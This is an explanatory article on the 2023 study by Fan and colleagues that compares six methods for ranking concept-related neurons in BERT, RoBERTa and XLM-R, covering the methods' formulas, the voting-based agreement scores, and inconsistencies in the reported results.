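# How far neuron interpretation methods agree: the 2023 evaluation by Fan, Dalvi, Durrani and Sajjad

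## What does it mean to find the neurons for a concept?

Neuron interpretation tries to match single neurons in an artificial neural network with concepts people can name, such as plural nouns or past-tense verbs. Nobody has an independent list of the right neurons for each concept, so Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, measured how much six methods for finding them in language models agree with each other. The best methods share over 60% of their top neurons, but many other pairs share far fewer. This matters because a claim that "neuron X encodes Y" often rests on one method.

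The study works with BERT, Google's 2018 language model, and two models of similar design, RoBERTa and XLM-R. Each model turns every word of a sentence into a list of 768 numbers, then revises the list in twelve successive steps, called layers, using information from the surrounding words. In this study, a neuron is one position in the list that a layer outputs, and its activation is the number at that position for a particular word. The activation also depends on the rest of the sentence, so a neuron has different activations for "bank" in a sentence about a river and in one about a loan. Some other research uses "neuron" to mean a unit inside a layer's feed-forward block.

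A concept is a labelled property of words. Fan and colleagues took their concepts from text with grammatical and semantic tags, so "plural noun" means the set of words that carry that tag. They write C for this set and Ĉ for the words without the tag. A method gives every neuron n a score R(n, C) and ranks the neurons by score. Different methods can produce different rankings for the same concept. Their conference poster illustrates this with two schematic rankings, one beginning with neurons 17, 53 and 1, and the other with 53, 77 and 17.

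Dalvi, Sajjad and Durrani (2023) published a software toolkit for this kind of analysis, along with a table of neurons and their concepts, in *NeuroX Library for Neuron Analysis of Deep NLP Models*. In the table, neuron 618 in layer 5 of BERT has the label "numbers", and the words that activate it most are 360, 370, 712, 14.24 and 550. Other labels fit less well. Neuron 585 in layer 1 of XLNet, another language model, has the label "third person singular" verb. Its top words include "achieves", "drops" and "lapses", but also "installments", a plural noun. Perhaps the neuron responds to words ending in s.

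Each of the six methods will rank all 768 neurons for any concept, and so place some at the top, even if the model does not represent that concept at all.

### Corpus-based methods

Two of the six methods are corpus-based, meaning they compute a statistic directly from the activations on labelled text. The other four are probing methods, which train a small classifier (a probe) to predict the concept from the activations and then derive the neuron ranking from the classifier. Both kinds need labelled words. Most important for what follows, the corpus-based methods score each neuron on its own, while a probe scores each neuron jointly with all the others.

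Probeless is the simplest. Its score is the neuron's average activation on words that have the property, minus its average on words that do not:

R(n, C) = μ(C) − μ(Ĉ)

The method gives a high score to neurons whose average activation is much higher when the concept is present. If the concept is plural nouns, a neuron that averages 1.4 on plural nouns and 0.3 on everything else scores 1.1, the difference between the two averages.

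This formula, as Fan and colleagues print it, differs from the original. Antverg and Belinkov (2021) introduced Probeless in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* with an absolute value, summing |q(z) − q(z′)| over pairs of labels, where q(z) is the mean activation for label z. With two labels, this is the size of the difference in means, regardless of direction. Without the absolute value, a neuron that drops from 0.5 to −1.0 when the concept appears scores −1.5 and ranks near the bottom, although its drop marks the concept as clearly as a rise would. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) describes one such neuron, a "switch" neuron in a translation model whose activation is positive for present-tense verbs and negative for past-tense ones. The printed formula would rank it high for the present tense and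 low for the past.

The omission may just be a slip in the text, since the Probeless code in NeuroX does take the absolute value. Three of the study's four authors maintain NeuroX, and Fan contributed several methods to it, but the study may have used a different version of the code to produce its lists.

The IoU method (for "intersection over union") starts from a threshold δ. Let A be the set of words on which the neuron's activation exceeds δ. The score is then

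R(n, C) = (number of words in both A and C) / (number of words in A or C or both)

Suppose a neuron exceeds the threshold on 100 words, the text has 200 plural nouns, and 80 words fall in both groups. The score is 80 / 220, or about 0.36. The method gives a high score to neurons whose high activations occur on the concept's words and nowhere else. How far an activation exceeds the threshold does not affect the score, and a neuron whose activation falls on the concept's words again scores low. The code also differs from the published formula here. The IoU module in NeuroX sets very small activations to zero and then ranks neurons by average precision, which measures how near the top the concept's words come when all words are sorted by activation. This is a reasonable score, but unlike the published formula, it uses the order of the activations above the threshold.

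A neuron's Probeless score also depends on the scale of its activations, so multiplying them by ten raises the score tenfold even though the neuron carries no more information. MeanSelect, a seventh method that Fan and colleagues propose in an appendix, removes this effect by dividing the difference in means by the neuron's range on the concept's words.

### Probing methods

Lasso, Ridge and LCA all train the same kind of linear classifier. It multiplies each activation by a weight θ, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability that the word has the property. Training looks for the weights that minimise a loss with two parts, the prediction error and a penalty on large weights. The neuron's score is the absolute size of its weight, R(n, C) = |θ(n)|, so neurons that fall for the concept count as much as neurons that rise. Only the penalty differs:

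Lasso: loss = −Σ log P(correct label) + λ₁ Σ |θ(n)|

Ridge: loss = −Σ log P(correct label) + λ₂ Σ θ(n)²

LCA: loss = −Σ log P(correct label) + λ₁ Σ |θ(n)| + λ₂ Σ θ(n)²

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how heavily the penalty counts; Fan and colleagues used 0.01 for both.

The Lasso (L1) penalty increases at a constant rate as a weight moves away from zero. A neuron that does not improve the prediction enough to offset this penalty gets a weight of exactly zero, so Lasso gives high scores to a few neurons that are each strongly predictive. Ridge uses the L2 penalty, which grows with the square of the weight. It penalizes tiny weights very little and large ones heavily, so nearly every neuron keeps some weight, and Ridge gives high scores to neurons that contribute to the prediction as a group. LCA (linguistic correlation analysis) adds both penalties, a combination called the elastic net. It gives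 high scores to strong predictors while allowing correlated neurons to score highly too.

The Gaussian method, from *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020), assumes that activations follow a multivariate Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve. A list of means and a table of covariances describe this distribution completely, and the entries for any subset of neurons give that subset's distribution. Fitting the model once therefore provides a probe for every possible subset.

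The ranking then grows one neuron at a time. Starting from an empty list F, each step adds

the neuron n that maximises P(C | F plus n)

where P is the likelihood that the probe for that subset gives to the correct labels. The first choice is the best single neuron, the second is the one that does best together with the first, and so on. A neuron's score is 768 minus its place in the list. The method gives a high score to neurons that add information to what the neurons already on the list supply.

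This step-by-step search is a shortcut. A layer of 768 neurons has roughly 2 × 10²² different subsets of ten, and as Antverg and Belinkov point out, finding the best subset is NP-hard, so no known method solves the problem efficiently in general. The greedy search needs under 300,000 comparisons to rank the whole layer, but it may miss a good subset whose neurons are unremarkable individually. The bell-curve assumption also introduces errors. More neurons can never carry less information about a concept, yet *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) reports that the Gaussian probe's estimate of the information sometimes falls, and can even turn negative, as neurons are added to the subset. Some neurons evidently do not fit the curve, and an informative neuron among them may never reach the top of the ranking.

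### Two neurons with nearly the same signal

This matters mainly because reasonable scores can pick out different neurons, as they must in a simple example with four neurons and invented numbers. Neurons a and b carry nearly the same signal, while c and d each carry a weaker signal of their own. All four have the same spread, so the classifier's ideal weight for a neuron with no near-copy equals the difference in means. The weights below are rounded and leave out the general shrinkage that any penalty causes.

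| Neuron | Difference in means (Probeless) | Weight under Lasso | Weight under Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2.00 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| b | 1.98 | 0 | 1.0 |
| c | 1.20 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| d | 1.10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Probeless scores each neuron separately and ranks a and b first. The classifiers' predictions depend almost entirely on the combined weight on a and b, which should be about 2 here. Lasso's penalty is the same whether the weights are 2 and 0 or 1 and 1, since both pairs add up to 2. Because a has a slightly cleaner signal, Lasso puts all the weight on a and none on b. Ridge's penalty is 4 for weights of 2 and 0 (2² + 0²) and 2 for weights of 1 and 1 (1² + 1²), so Ridge divides the weight between the two neurons.

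The top two neurons are then a and b for Probeless, a and c for Lasso, and c and d for Ridge. Probeless and Ridge have no neuron in common, even though both calculations are correct. The Gaussian method would select a and c, as Lasso does, because b adds almost nothing once a is on the list.

Zou and Hastie (2005) showed in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* that in linear regression, any strictly convex penalty, such as Ridge's, gives two identical predictors equal weights. The Lasso penalty does not determine how the weight is split between them, and in practice Lasso tends to keep one member of a highly correlated group, chosen more or less arbitrarily. The same reasoning applies to the classifiers in the 2023 study, because when two neurons are identical, the predictions depend only on the sum of their weights. *Genomic selection using regularized linear regression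 models*, a paper on predicting breeding values from genetic markers, states that under Ridge, each of k identical predictors gets 1/k of the weight that one would get alone.

A large group of near-copies can therefore be missing from the top of Ridge's list even when its shared signal is the strongest in the layer, but it can also fill the top. If c and d had scored 0.8 and 0.7 in the example, a and b would have come first under Ridge too. Near-copies move up or down the list together, and their rank depends on how many there are.

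LCA contains Ridge's squared term, so it too divides the weight evenly between exact copies. For near-copies, Zou and Hastie proved a limit on the difference between the two weights, proportional to √(2(1 − ρ)) / λ₂, where ρ is the correlation between the predictors. The limit approaches zero as ρ approaches 1 and grows as λ₂ shrinks. With a small λ₂, LCA can give results much like Lasso's.

### Why there may be no single correct list

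Fan and colleagues write that different sets of neurons can represent the same concept and that no single correct answer exists. They therefore doubt that better methods would settle which ranking is right. Three features of language models support their view.

Redundancy is one reason two methods can find different neurons for the same concept. Sajjad and colleagues report an earlier analysis that found 85% of the neurons across pre-trained models to be redundant. Part of the cause is dropout, a training technique that switches off a random selection of neurons at each step. A signal present in only one neuron is lost whenever that neuron is off, so training favours networks with spare copies. If ten neurons carry a concept and ten others duplicate them, two methods could each return a different set of ten, with no overlap, and both would be correct.

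Many neurons also respond to more than one concept, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. Suppose a neuron activates strongly for both plural nouns and third-person verbs. Whether it belongs on the list for plural nouns depends on the list's purpose. It carries information about plural nouns, but a high activation alone does not distinguish them from the verbs. A probe can give such a neuron a large weight and use other neurons to cancel out its response to the verbs. The IoU method lowers the neuron's score for every verb on which its activation exceeds the threshold. Fan and colleagues state that Probeless cannot discover neurons with several functions. That seems too strong, because one neuron can rank high for two concepts when a researcher runs the method once for each. However, the ranking for one concept cannot show that the neuron has another role.

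Concepts often spread over many neurons. According to the survey, closed classes such as articles or the months of the year sit in fewer neurons than open classes such as nouns. It also reports that capturing a grammatical property took up to 35 neurons in BERT but only two in fastText, an older system that gives each word one fixed list of numbers. If a concept spreads thinly over 200 neurons, their scores will differ little, and the ten highest-scoring neurons may depend as much on the sample of text as on the model.

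In the extreme case, called superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern across many neurons and letting the patterns overlap. A concept is then a direction in the 768-dimensional activation space. A ranking of single neurons can at best list those with the largest components in that direction, and most of them also belong to the patterns of other concepts. Fan and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that none of the six methods explicitly identifies neurons shared in this way.

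## How can methods be compared when nobody knows the right neurons?

Researchers usually test a ranking by training a new classifier to predict the concept from the activations of only the top neurons, say the first 30 of 768. They then measure its accuracy on words it has not seen. High accuracy counts as evidence that the method found the right neurons. Sajjad and colleagues describe comparing this classifier with one trained on random neurons and another trained on the neurons that the method ranked lowest.

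Fan and colleagues ran this test on BERT's part-of-speech concepts, using a linear classifier with no penalty on its weights. They gave the classifier equal numbers of words with and without the concept, so guessing would score 0.5. The accuracies below are averages over all the concepts and layers.

| Neurons used | 30 | 50 | 70 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
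| Lasso | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Probeless | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| IoU method | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Random choice | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

All four methods beat random choice at every set size, so their rankings carry some information. But 100 random neurons score 0.92, the same as Probeless's top 30, so a score of 0.92 alone doesn't show that a ranking is good. Ridge's lead over random choice also shrinks from 14 points with 30 neurons to 6 points with 100.

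### Why random neurons do well

Fan and colleagues attribute the high random scores to memorisation. A classifier that saw "dog" labelled as a noun in training can label it correctly in the test by recognising the word, even if the neurons don't represent nouns as a category. One of the study's concepts, the tag TO, covers only the word "to", so recognising the word and recognising the category are the same task.

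Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition, and trained probes to predict these tags from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. Since the tags follow no rule, a probe has to memorise them word by word. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% accuracy on the real parts of speech and 92.8% on the random tags. A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real parts of speech but only 71.2% on the random tags. Linear classifiers like the one in the 2023 test therefore memorise less, but they still memorise a good deal.

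Random neurons may also score well because they do carry the concept, as one would expect if a model stores the same information many times over. Two papers on hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods, favour this explanation. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) trained probes on units inside the feed-forward blocks to tell a model's correct answers to medical questions from its false ones. Selected units clearly beat random ones only in sets smaller than about 50, and the difference had gone by about 300. In BioMistral-7B, a random set of 500 units scored 0.807 and the whole layer scored 0.769, where guessing scores 0.5. In *NeuroActiSep*, Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026) report the same pattern for general factual questions. Selection can help in very small sets, but random sets compete well in larger ones.

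A similar problem affects sparse autoencoders, a newer technique that replaces neurons with learned features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that when a probe used five features, autoencoders with partly random, frozen weights did only 3 to 8% worse than fully trained ones.

Fan and colleagues' table cannot distinguish memorisation from redundancy. Random tags would help, since a classifier that scores high on the real concept and low on random tags is probably not just memorising words. Sajjad and colleagues mention an earlier study that adapted this check to neuron probes and found that the probes did reflect the linguistic task. But if almost any 100 neurons contain the concept, the check does little to identify the right 100.

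### The sentiment neuron

This difficulty applies to a well-known claim about a single neuron. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a language model with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews. Using one unit, they could classify film reviews as positive or negative with 92.30% accuracy, and using all 4,096 raised this only to 92.88%. They took this to suggest that nearly everything the model retained about sentiment was in that one unit.

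Donnelly and Roegiest, in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, removed the sentiment neuron from the classifier's inputs and retrained it. Its accuracy on the same collection of film reviews fell from 92.28% to 91.77%, while on a set of shorter reviews it rose from 91.76% to 91.87%. They then trained 1,000 classifiers on the shorter reviews, each with 100 randomly chosen neurons, and most were more accurate than the sentiment neuron alone, which reached 88.52%. When they instead removed neurons in order of weight, largest first, accuracy stayed above the sentiment neuron's until only the 100 or so lowest-weighted neurons were left.

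The re-analysis shows that other neurons also carry plenty of information about sentiment, which the single neuron's high accuracy had seemed to rule out. Comparing 100 neurons with one is a little unfair, though, and the result does not show that the sentiment neuron is unimportant, because a single neuron that comes close to 100 others in accuracy is still unusual.

### Why the test favours some methods

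The test measures how useful neurons are to a linear classifier. Lasso and Ridge rank neurons on the same basis, but Probeless does not. In the earlier example with four neurons, Probeless chose the near-copies a and b, while Lasso chose a and c. Lasso's pair would score higher in the test, even though b follows the concept more closely than c does. Lasso's list is better for predicting the concept from a few neurons, while Probeless's is better for finding all the neurons that respond to it.

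The table is weak evidence that this happens in practice. Ridge leads Probeless by two or three points, but Lasso leads Probeless by at most one point and ties with it at 70 and 100 neurons. Ridge may also lead simply because its list is better. Antverg and Belinkov have stronger evidence because they paired one method's ranking with another method's probe.

Other tests are also biased toward particular methods. Sajjad and colleagues describe one called concept selectivity, which uses the same difference in average activation as Probeless, so Probeless is almost certain to score best.

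### Letting the methods vote

Fan and colleagues used voting theory, which studies how to combine the preferences of many voters into one result. Researchers had already used it to merge the results of several search engines and to compare translation systems. Here the methods are the voters and the neurons are the candidates. Fan and colleagues hypothesize that neurons picked by many methods are more informative than others, so agreement may be a sign of correctness. They do not test this assumption, and methods can also agree because they share a bias.

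*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) uses similar voting to list neurons that respond to emotions in a model that processes images and text, rather than to grade methods. It combines the rankings of four selection methods and keeps the neurons with the best overall placing. It also treats disagreement between the methods as informative, because each captures a different way for a neuron to be sensitive to emotion. On that view, a method that disagrees with the rest may have found something they missed, even though it would do badly under Fan and colleagues' scores.

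Standard measures of agreement between rankings, such as Spearman's correlation, need both rankings to contain the same items. Fan and colleagues compare only the top s neurons of each ranking, since the order further down may be mostly noise, and two such lists can contain different neurons. They therefore start from the overlap score of two lists:

overlap score = (neurons on both lists) / (distinct neurons on either list)

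This is the formula of the IoU method, applied to lists of neurons instead of sets of words. Two lists of 30 neurons that share 20 contain 40 distinct neurons in total, so they score only 0.5, even though two thirds of each list also appears in the other. In general, two lists of equal length with an overlap score of J share a fraction 2J / (1 + J) of their neurons.

AvgOverlap is a method's mean overlap score with each of the other methods. It ignores the order of the neurons within a list.

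NeuronVote takes some account of ranking order, using a points system called the Borda count. A neuron gets s points from each of the other methods that ranks it first, s − 1 from each that ranks it second, and so on down to 1. The s neurons with the highest total points form a combined list. The tested method's NeuronVote is its overlap score with this list.

Both scores use a leave-one-out procedure, which tests each method against a list combined from the other methods' votes. This prevents a method from raising its score by voting for its own neurons, but each method is compared with a slightly different list.

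An invented example with lists of three shows how the scores work. The two voters have the lists from Fan and colleagues' poster.

| Method | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probeless (voter) | 17 | 53 | 1 |
| LCA (voter) | 53 | 77 | 17 |
| Tested method | 53 | 20 | 77 |

The tested method shares only neuron 53 with Probeless, and the two lists contain five distinct neurons, so their overlap score is 1/5 = 0.2. It shares neurons 53 and 77 with LCA, and those two lists contain four distinct neurons, so the score is 2/4 = 0.5. Its AvgOverlap is (0.2 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.35.

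For NeuronVote, neuron 53 gets 2 points from Probeless and 3 from LCA, for a total of 5. Neuron 17 gets 3 + 1 = 4, neuron 77 gets 2 and neuron 1 gets 1. The combined list is therefore 53, 17, 77. The tested method's list includes two of these three neurons, and the two lists together contain four distinct neurons, so its NeuronVote is 2/4 = 0.5.

NeuronVote is higher here because neuron 1, which only Probeless chose, dropped out of the combined list. AvgOverlap lowers the tested method's score for every such choice. A method that chose exactly 53, 17 and 77 would get a perfect NeuronVote of 1 but an AvgOverlap of only 0.75, because the voters disagree. In the study's BERT results, NeuronVote is roughly twice AvgOverlap for every method, so a NeuronVote of 0.5 does not mean that a typical pair of methods has an overlap score of 0.5.

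Fan and colleagues wanted a method to score higher when all the voting methods also select the neuron it ranks first than when they all select the one it ranks tenth. NeuronVote does not quite achieve this. It uses the order of neurons in the voting methods' lists, but its final step compares two sets, which ignores the order in the tested method's list. The tested method would still score 0.5 if it had ranked neuron 53 last.

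### Models, concepts and the chance level

The study applied both scores to BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R, with concepts from three kinds of labelled text:

- 20 part-of-speech tags, such as plural noun or past-tense verb.
- 3 semantic tags, one of which marks the present tense.
- 10 chunking tags, which mark whether a word begins or continues a phrase of a certain type, such as a noun phrase.

Every method ranked the neurons of one layer at a time. Fan and colleagues compared the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons and averaged the results. Because the scores depend on how many neurons are compared, they used the same number for every method. They left out concepts with fewer than 200 examples and used 70% of the words for training.

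They also scored a random ranking, and a short calculation shows what to expect from it. Each neuron on one random list of 30 has a 30 in 768 chance of being on another, so two such lists share on average

30 × 30 / 768 ≈ 1.2 neurons.

That leaves about 58.8 distinct neurons, and an overlap score of 1.2 / 58.8, or about 0.02. The same calculation gives about 0.007 for lists of 10 and 0.034 for lists of 50, and the three scores average about 0.02. Fan and colleagues measured 0.021 for part-of-speech concepts in BERT on both AvgOverlap and NeuronVote. The two scores are the same here because a random list is no more likely to match a combined list than any other list of the same length.

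An overlap score of 0.2 is therefore about ten times the chance level. The highest score one could reasonably expect is less clear, because even a single method may choose different neurons given a different sample of text. *FearCaut-Qwen* measures this by repeating its selection on 50 resamples of the data and computing the overlap with the original list. Fan and colleagues report no such figure, so some of the disagreement they found between methods may come from the sample. The risk is greatest for rare concepts. Plural proper nouns had only 204 examples, so the probes had to set 768 weights from about 286 training words, including those without the tag.

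## How much did the six methods agree?

Fan and colleagues conclude that the methods overlap substantially. In the abstract, they write that the ranking methods share over 60% of their rankings, but in the introduction they limit this claim to the best-performing methods. The narrower claim fits the results better. Six methods make 15 pairs, and in BERT they report only two above 60%: Probeless with LCA (66%) and LCA with Lasso (up to 64%). Probeless and Lasso reach 55%.

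The remaining pairs all include Ridge, the IoU method or Gaussian. Ridge overlaps with other methods by at most 29%. Probeless and the IoU method overlap by at most 30%, even though both work directly from the activations. Gaussian has no substantial overlap with any other method. A random list overlaps with the methods' lists by less than 3%.

The paper does not make clear what these percentages measure. It defines the overlap of two methods in one place as the overlap score and in another as the neurons that both lists contain. So 66% could be an overlap score or the fraction of neurons that the two lists share, and for lists of 30 neurons these differ considerably.

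| Pair (BERT) | Reported overlap | Neurons shared, if a shared fraction | Neurons shared, if an overlap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probeless and LCA | 66% | 20 | 24 |
| LCA and Lasso | up to 64% | 19 | 23 |
| Probeless and Lasso | 55% | 16–17 | 21 |
| Probeless and IoU method | up to 30% | 9 | 14 |
| Ridge and any other method | up to 29% | 9 | 13 |

The other numbers in the paper give conflicting evidence about whether these percentages are overlap scores or shared fractions. Random lists share about 4% of their neurons on average, which is an overlap score of about 2%, so "less than 3%" suggests overlap scores. The 66% and 55% come from layer 1, and the averages for that layer suggest shared fractions. Probeless has an AvgOverlap of 0.262 there, so its overlap scores with the five other methods add up to 1.31. If 0.66 and 0.55 were two of those scores, only 0.10 would be left for Ridge,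 the IoU method and Gaussian together, close to the 0.06 that three random lists would give. As shared fractions, 66% and 55% correspond to overlap scores of about 0.49 and 0.38, which leaves a more plausible 0.44 for the other three methods.

On either reading, the best pairs in BERT share roughly two thirds of their neurons or more, and most pairs share less than half.

### Averages in the three models

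The averages for BERT cover the part-of-speech concepts, three list lengths and layers 1, 6 and 12. The middle column converts AvgOverlap into an approximate number of shared neurons for lists of 30.

| Method | AvgOverlap | Neurons shared out of 30 | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 | 13 | 0.532 |
| LCA | 0.258 | 12 | 0.514 |
| Lasso | 0.240 | 12 | 0.473 |
| Ridge | 0.177 | 9 | 0.362 |
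| IoU method | 0.156 | 8 | 0.365 |
| Gaussian | 0.086 | 5 | 0.169 |
| Random ranking | 0.021 | 1 | 0.021 |

Gaussian, the lowest-scoring method, scores four times as high as a random ranking, so all six methods pick up something in common. But even Probeless, which scores highest, shares on average fewer than half of its neurons with another method.

Agreement between pairs of methods varied widely around that average. In a separate test, Fan and colleagues let one method vote at a time. The combined list was then that method's own list, so NeuronVote measured the overlap between two methods. Probeless scored 0.524 with LCA, 0.449 with Lasso, 0.274 with the IoU method, 0.270 with Ridge and 0.110 with Gaussian. With lists of 30 neurons, Probeless would share about 21 with LCA and 6 with Gaussian. Fan and colleagues do not name the model used in this test, though the scores are close to those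 for BERT's middle layers.

Agreement looks much stronger in RoBERTa and XLM-R than in BERT. In layer 6, Probeless has an AvgOverlap of 0.303 in BERT, 0.461 in RoBERTa and 0.440 in XLM-R. The last two correspond to shared fractions of 63% and 61%. Averaging AvgOverlap over the six methods gives the mean for all 15 pairs. In layer 6, this mean is 0.23 in BERT, 0.39 in RoBERTa and 0.36 in XLM-R, or about 11, 17 and 16 shared neurons out of 30. The abstract's "over 60%" is therefore fairly close for an average pair in RoBERTa, but much too high for one in BERT.

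NeuronVote shows hardly any such difference between the models. Probeless scores 0.550 in BERT's layer 6, 0.589 in RoBERTa's and 0.590 in XLM-R's, while LCA scores slightly lower in RoBERTa and XLM-R than in BERT. If the methods agreed so much more in RoBERTa, their lists should also be closer to the combined list. Perhaps Fan et al. calculated AvgOverlap slightly differently across the models.

Other inconsistencies also make small differences hard to trust:

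- The layer-by-layer scores for BERT give Probeless an average of 0.304 over layers 1, 6 and 12, but the summary gives 0.269.
- In layer 12, five of the seven AvgOverlap scores for BERT are identical to those for XLM-R to three decimal places, which suggests a copying error.
- Gaussian's NeuronVote in XLM-R is 0.135 in layer 6 but 0.037 in layer 5 and 0.033 in layer 7.

Despite these problems, agreement is still far above chance but very uneven. The problems matter more for the claim that Probeless is the most consistent method, because its lead is sometimes small. For parts of speech, Probeless has the highest NeuronVote in every layer of RoBERTa and XLM-R, but in BERT, LCA scores slightly higher than Probeless in nine of 13 cases (the 12 layers plus the input to the first layer). For chunking, Probeless leads in all nine reported combinations of model and layer, and for semantic tags it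 leads in six of nine.

### The last layer

LCA and Lasso agree much less with the other methods in the last layer. The table gives NeuronVote scores for part-of-speech concepts, first in layer 6 and then in layer 12. It includes MeanSelect, the rescaled version of Probeless.

| Method | BERT | RoBERTa | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCA | 0.544 → 0.391 | 0.495 → 0.380 | 0.531 → 0.373 |
| Lasso | 0.545 → 0.395 | 0.453 → 0.350 | 0.471 → 0.267 |
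| Ridge | 0.405 → 0.360 | 0.491 → 0.510 | 0.446 → 0.455 |
| Probeless | 0.550 → 0.515 | 0.589 → 0.580 | 0.590 → 0.497 |
| MeanSelect | 0.476 → 0.402 | 0.451 → 0.328 | 0.408 → 0.253 |

Fan and colleagues attribute the drop to correlated neurons. Lasso tends to keep only one neuron from a correlated group, so its list should differ more from the other methods' lists in a layer with many such groups. Ridge does not have this problem, and its score rises slightly in RoBERTa and XLM-R, but it falls in BERT too. They report no measurement of how correlated the neurons are, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

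The scale of the activations may also matter. Sajjad and colleagues point out that neurons' variance differs strikingly between layers, and that this especially affects linear classifiers. A neuron whose activation varies little needs a large weight to influence the prediction, but the penalty discourages large weights.

MeanSelect's scores give this explanation some support. MeanSelect evaluates each neuron separately, so correlations between neurons cannot change its ranking. It differs from Probeless only in dividing by the range, yet its score drops more than Probeless's in all three models. This evidence is indirect, because a method's NeuronVote can also fall when the other methods' lists change.

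For the same reason, a lower score in the last layer does not show that LCA and Lasso find worse neurons there. In another version of the paper, Fan and colleagues write that their scores measure compatibility, not how good a ranking is. But in the published version, they cite Probeless's steady scores as support for calling it the most reliable method.

### How independent are the methods that agree?

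LCA and Lasso were likely to agree because LCA's loss is Lasso's loss plus a squared penalty, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between less similar methods. The squared penalty may also have had little effect in this study. With both constants at 0.01, the Lasso penalty pulls every nonzero weight θ towards zero with a force of 0.01 and the squared penalty with a force of 0.02 × |θ|, so the Lasso penalty is stronger when |θ| is below 0.5. This may be why LCA has an overlap score of 0.516 with Lasso but only 0.240 with Ridge.

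The agreement between Probeless and LCA is more informative. Probeless involves no probe at all, which Antverg and Belinkov present as one of its advantages. But a linear classifier and a difference in means are more closely related than they look. Suppose all the classifier's weights are still zero, so that it gives every word a probability of one half. With m words in each class, the prediction error then falls as neuron n's weight increases, at a rate of

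(m / 2) × (μ(C) − μ(Ĉ))

This is the Probeless score times a constant. If the Lasso penalty is so strong that only one neuron gets a nonzero weight, that neuron is the one with the largest difference in means, in either direction. The original form of Probeless, which uses the absolute value, also ranks that neuron first. As the penalty weakens, more neurons get weight and the two lists can diverge, as they did in the earlier example with near-copies. Some of the agreement between Probeless and the two methods with a Lasso penalty may therefore come from the mathematics and would appear in any model.

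Fan and colleagues also checked whether the results depend on who votes. They compared Probeless with LCA using every possible combination of the other four methods as voters, which makes 15 combinations. LCA scored higher in only three, and Lasso was a voter in each:

| Voters | Probeless | LCA |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.449 | 0.516 |
| Lasso and Ridge | 0.404 | 0.410 |
| Lasso and Gaussian | 0.272 | 0.275 |
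| Gaussian, Ridge and IoU method | 0.265 | 0.229 |
| All four | 0.368 | 0.342 |

Probeless won all seven comparisons in which Lasso did not vote. It also beat Lasso in all 15 combinations when LCA replaced Lasso as a voter. So its lead does not depend on any one similar method, but its score does depend on which methods vote. With only Gaussian, Ridge and the IoU method voting, Probeless scores 0.265, and adding Lasso raises this to 0.368. Adding Lasso raises LCA's score by about as much. A good part of the top three methods' high scores therefore comes from their agreement with each other.

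### New methods and the lobby problem

Fan and colleagues propose MeanSelect to show how researchers could use the scores to assess a new method. It gets a NeuronVote of 0.476 in BERT's layer 6, and they treat such scores as a measure of confidence in the method. But Probeless is now one of the voting methods, and MeanSelect is a rescaled version of it.

To see the problem, suppose someone submitted an exact copy of Probeless under a new name. It would have an overlap score of 1 with Probeless and, in BERT, an average of 0.269 with the other five methods. Its AvgOverlap would be

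(1 + 5 × 0.269) / 6 ≈ 0.39

The copy would score higher than the original's 0.269 without finding any new neurons. MeanSelect's results in BERT somewhat resemble this case. Its AvgOverlap is higher than Probeless's in every layer except the last, for example 0.374 against 0.303 in layer 6. In RoBERTa and XLM-R it scores lower than Probeless, so the rescaling does change the list.

The authors acknowledge that MeanSelect's overlap with Probeless is unsurprising. They instead cite its overlap with LCA and Lasso, and report an overlap of at least 0.23 with every method except Gaussian. This is better evidence, but LCA and Lasso overlap heavily with Probeless, so almost any variant of Probeless would overlap with them too. A fairer test would leave Probeless out of the vote.

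Fan and colleagues warn that several methods that always produce nearly the same ranking can form a "lobby", which lowers the score of any new method that ranks neurons differently. A method that finds an entirely different set of neurons will also score low. They address this by including many methods with different theoretical bases and using the pairwise heatmaps to spot a lobby. They consider the second case "more theoretical than practical" if the methods are varied enough.

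The heatmaps help by showing that Probeless, LCA and Lasso form a group. But only six methods contribute votes, and three of them rank neurons by the weights of the same kind of classifier. Gaussian may score low because it is a poor method, and Fan et al. cite earlier evidence that it memorises the task. However, it also tends to skip near-duplicate neurons that Probeless includes, so we would expect a low overlap even if it worked well, and the score alone can't show which explanation is right.

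### Agreement in newer models

*Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) found that agreement is also uneven in much larger language models. The study ranked rows of a model's weight matrices by their general importance to the model. Each row produces one output number. Two of the ranking methods, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and integrated gradients, trace the model's output back to its components. These two and a Borda combination of them had mean overlap scores of about 0.63 to 0.68 in LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Some of this overlap arises because the combination is made from the other two rankings.

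Simpler methods, which use the size of the weights or activations, agreed less consistently. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, their mean overlap score was 0.72 in the attention layers, which bring in information from other words, but 0.44 in the feed-forward layers. In Qwen3-8B, the scores were 0.49 and 0.37 respectively. None of these scores are directly comparable with those from 2023, because the lists covered 30% of all rows, and two random lists of that size would score about 0.18.

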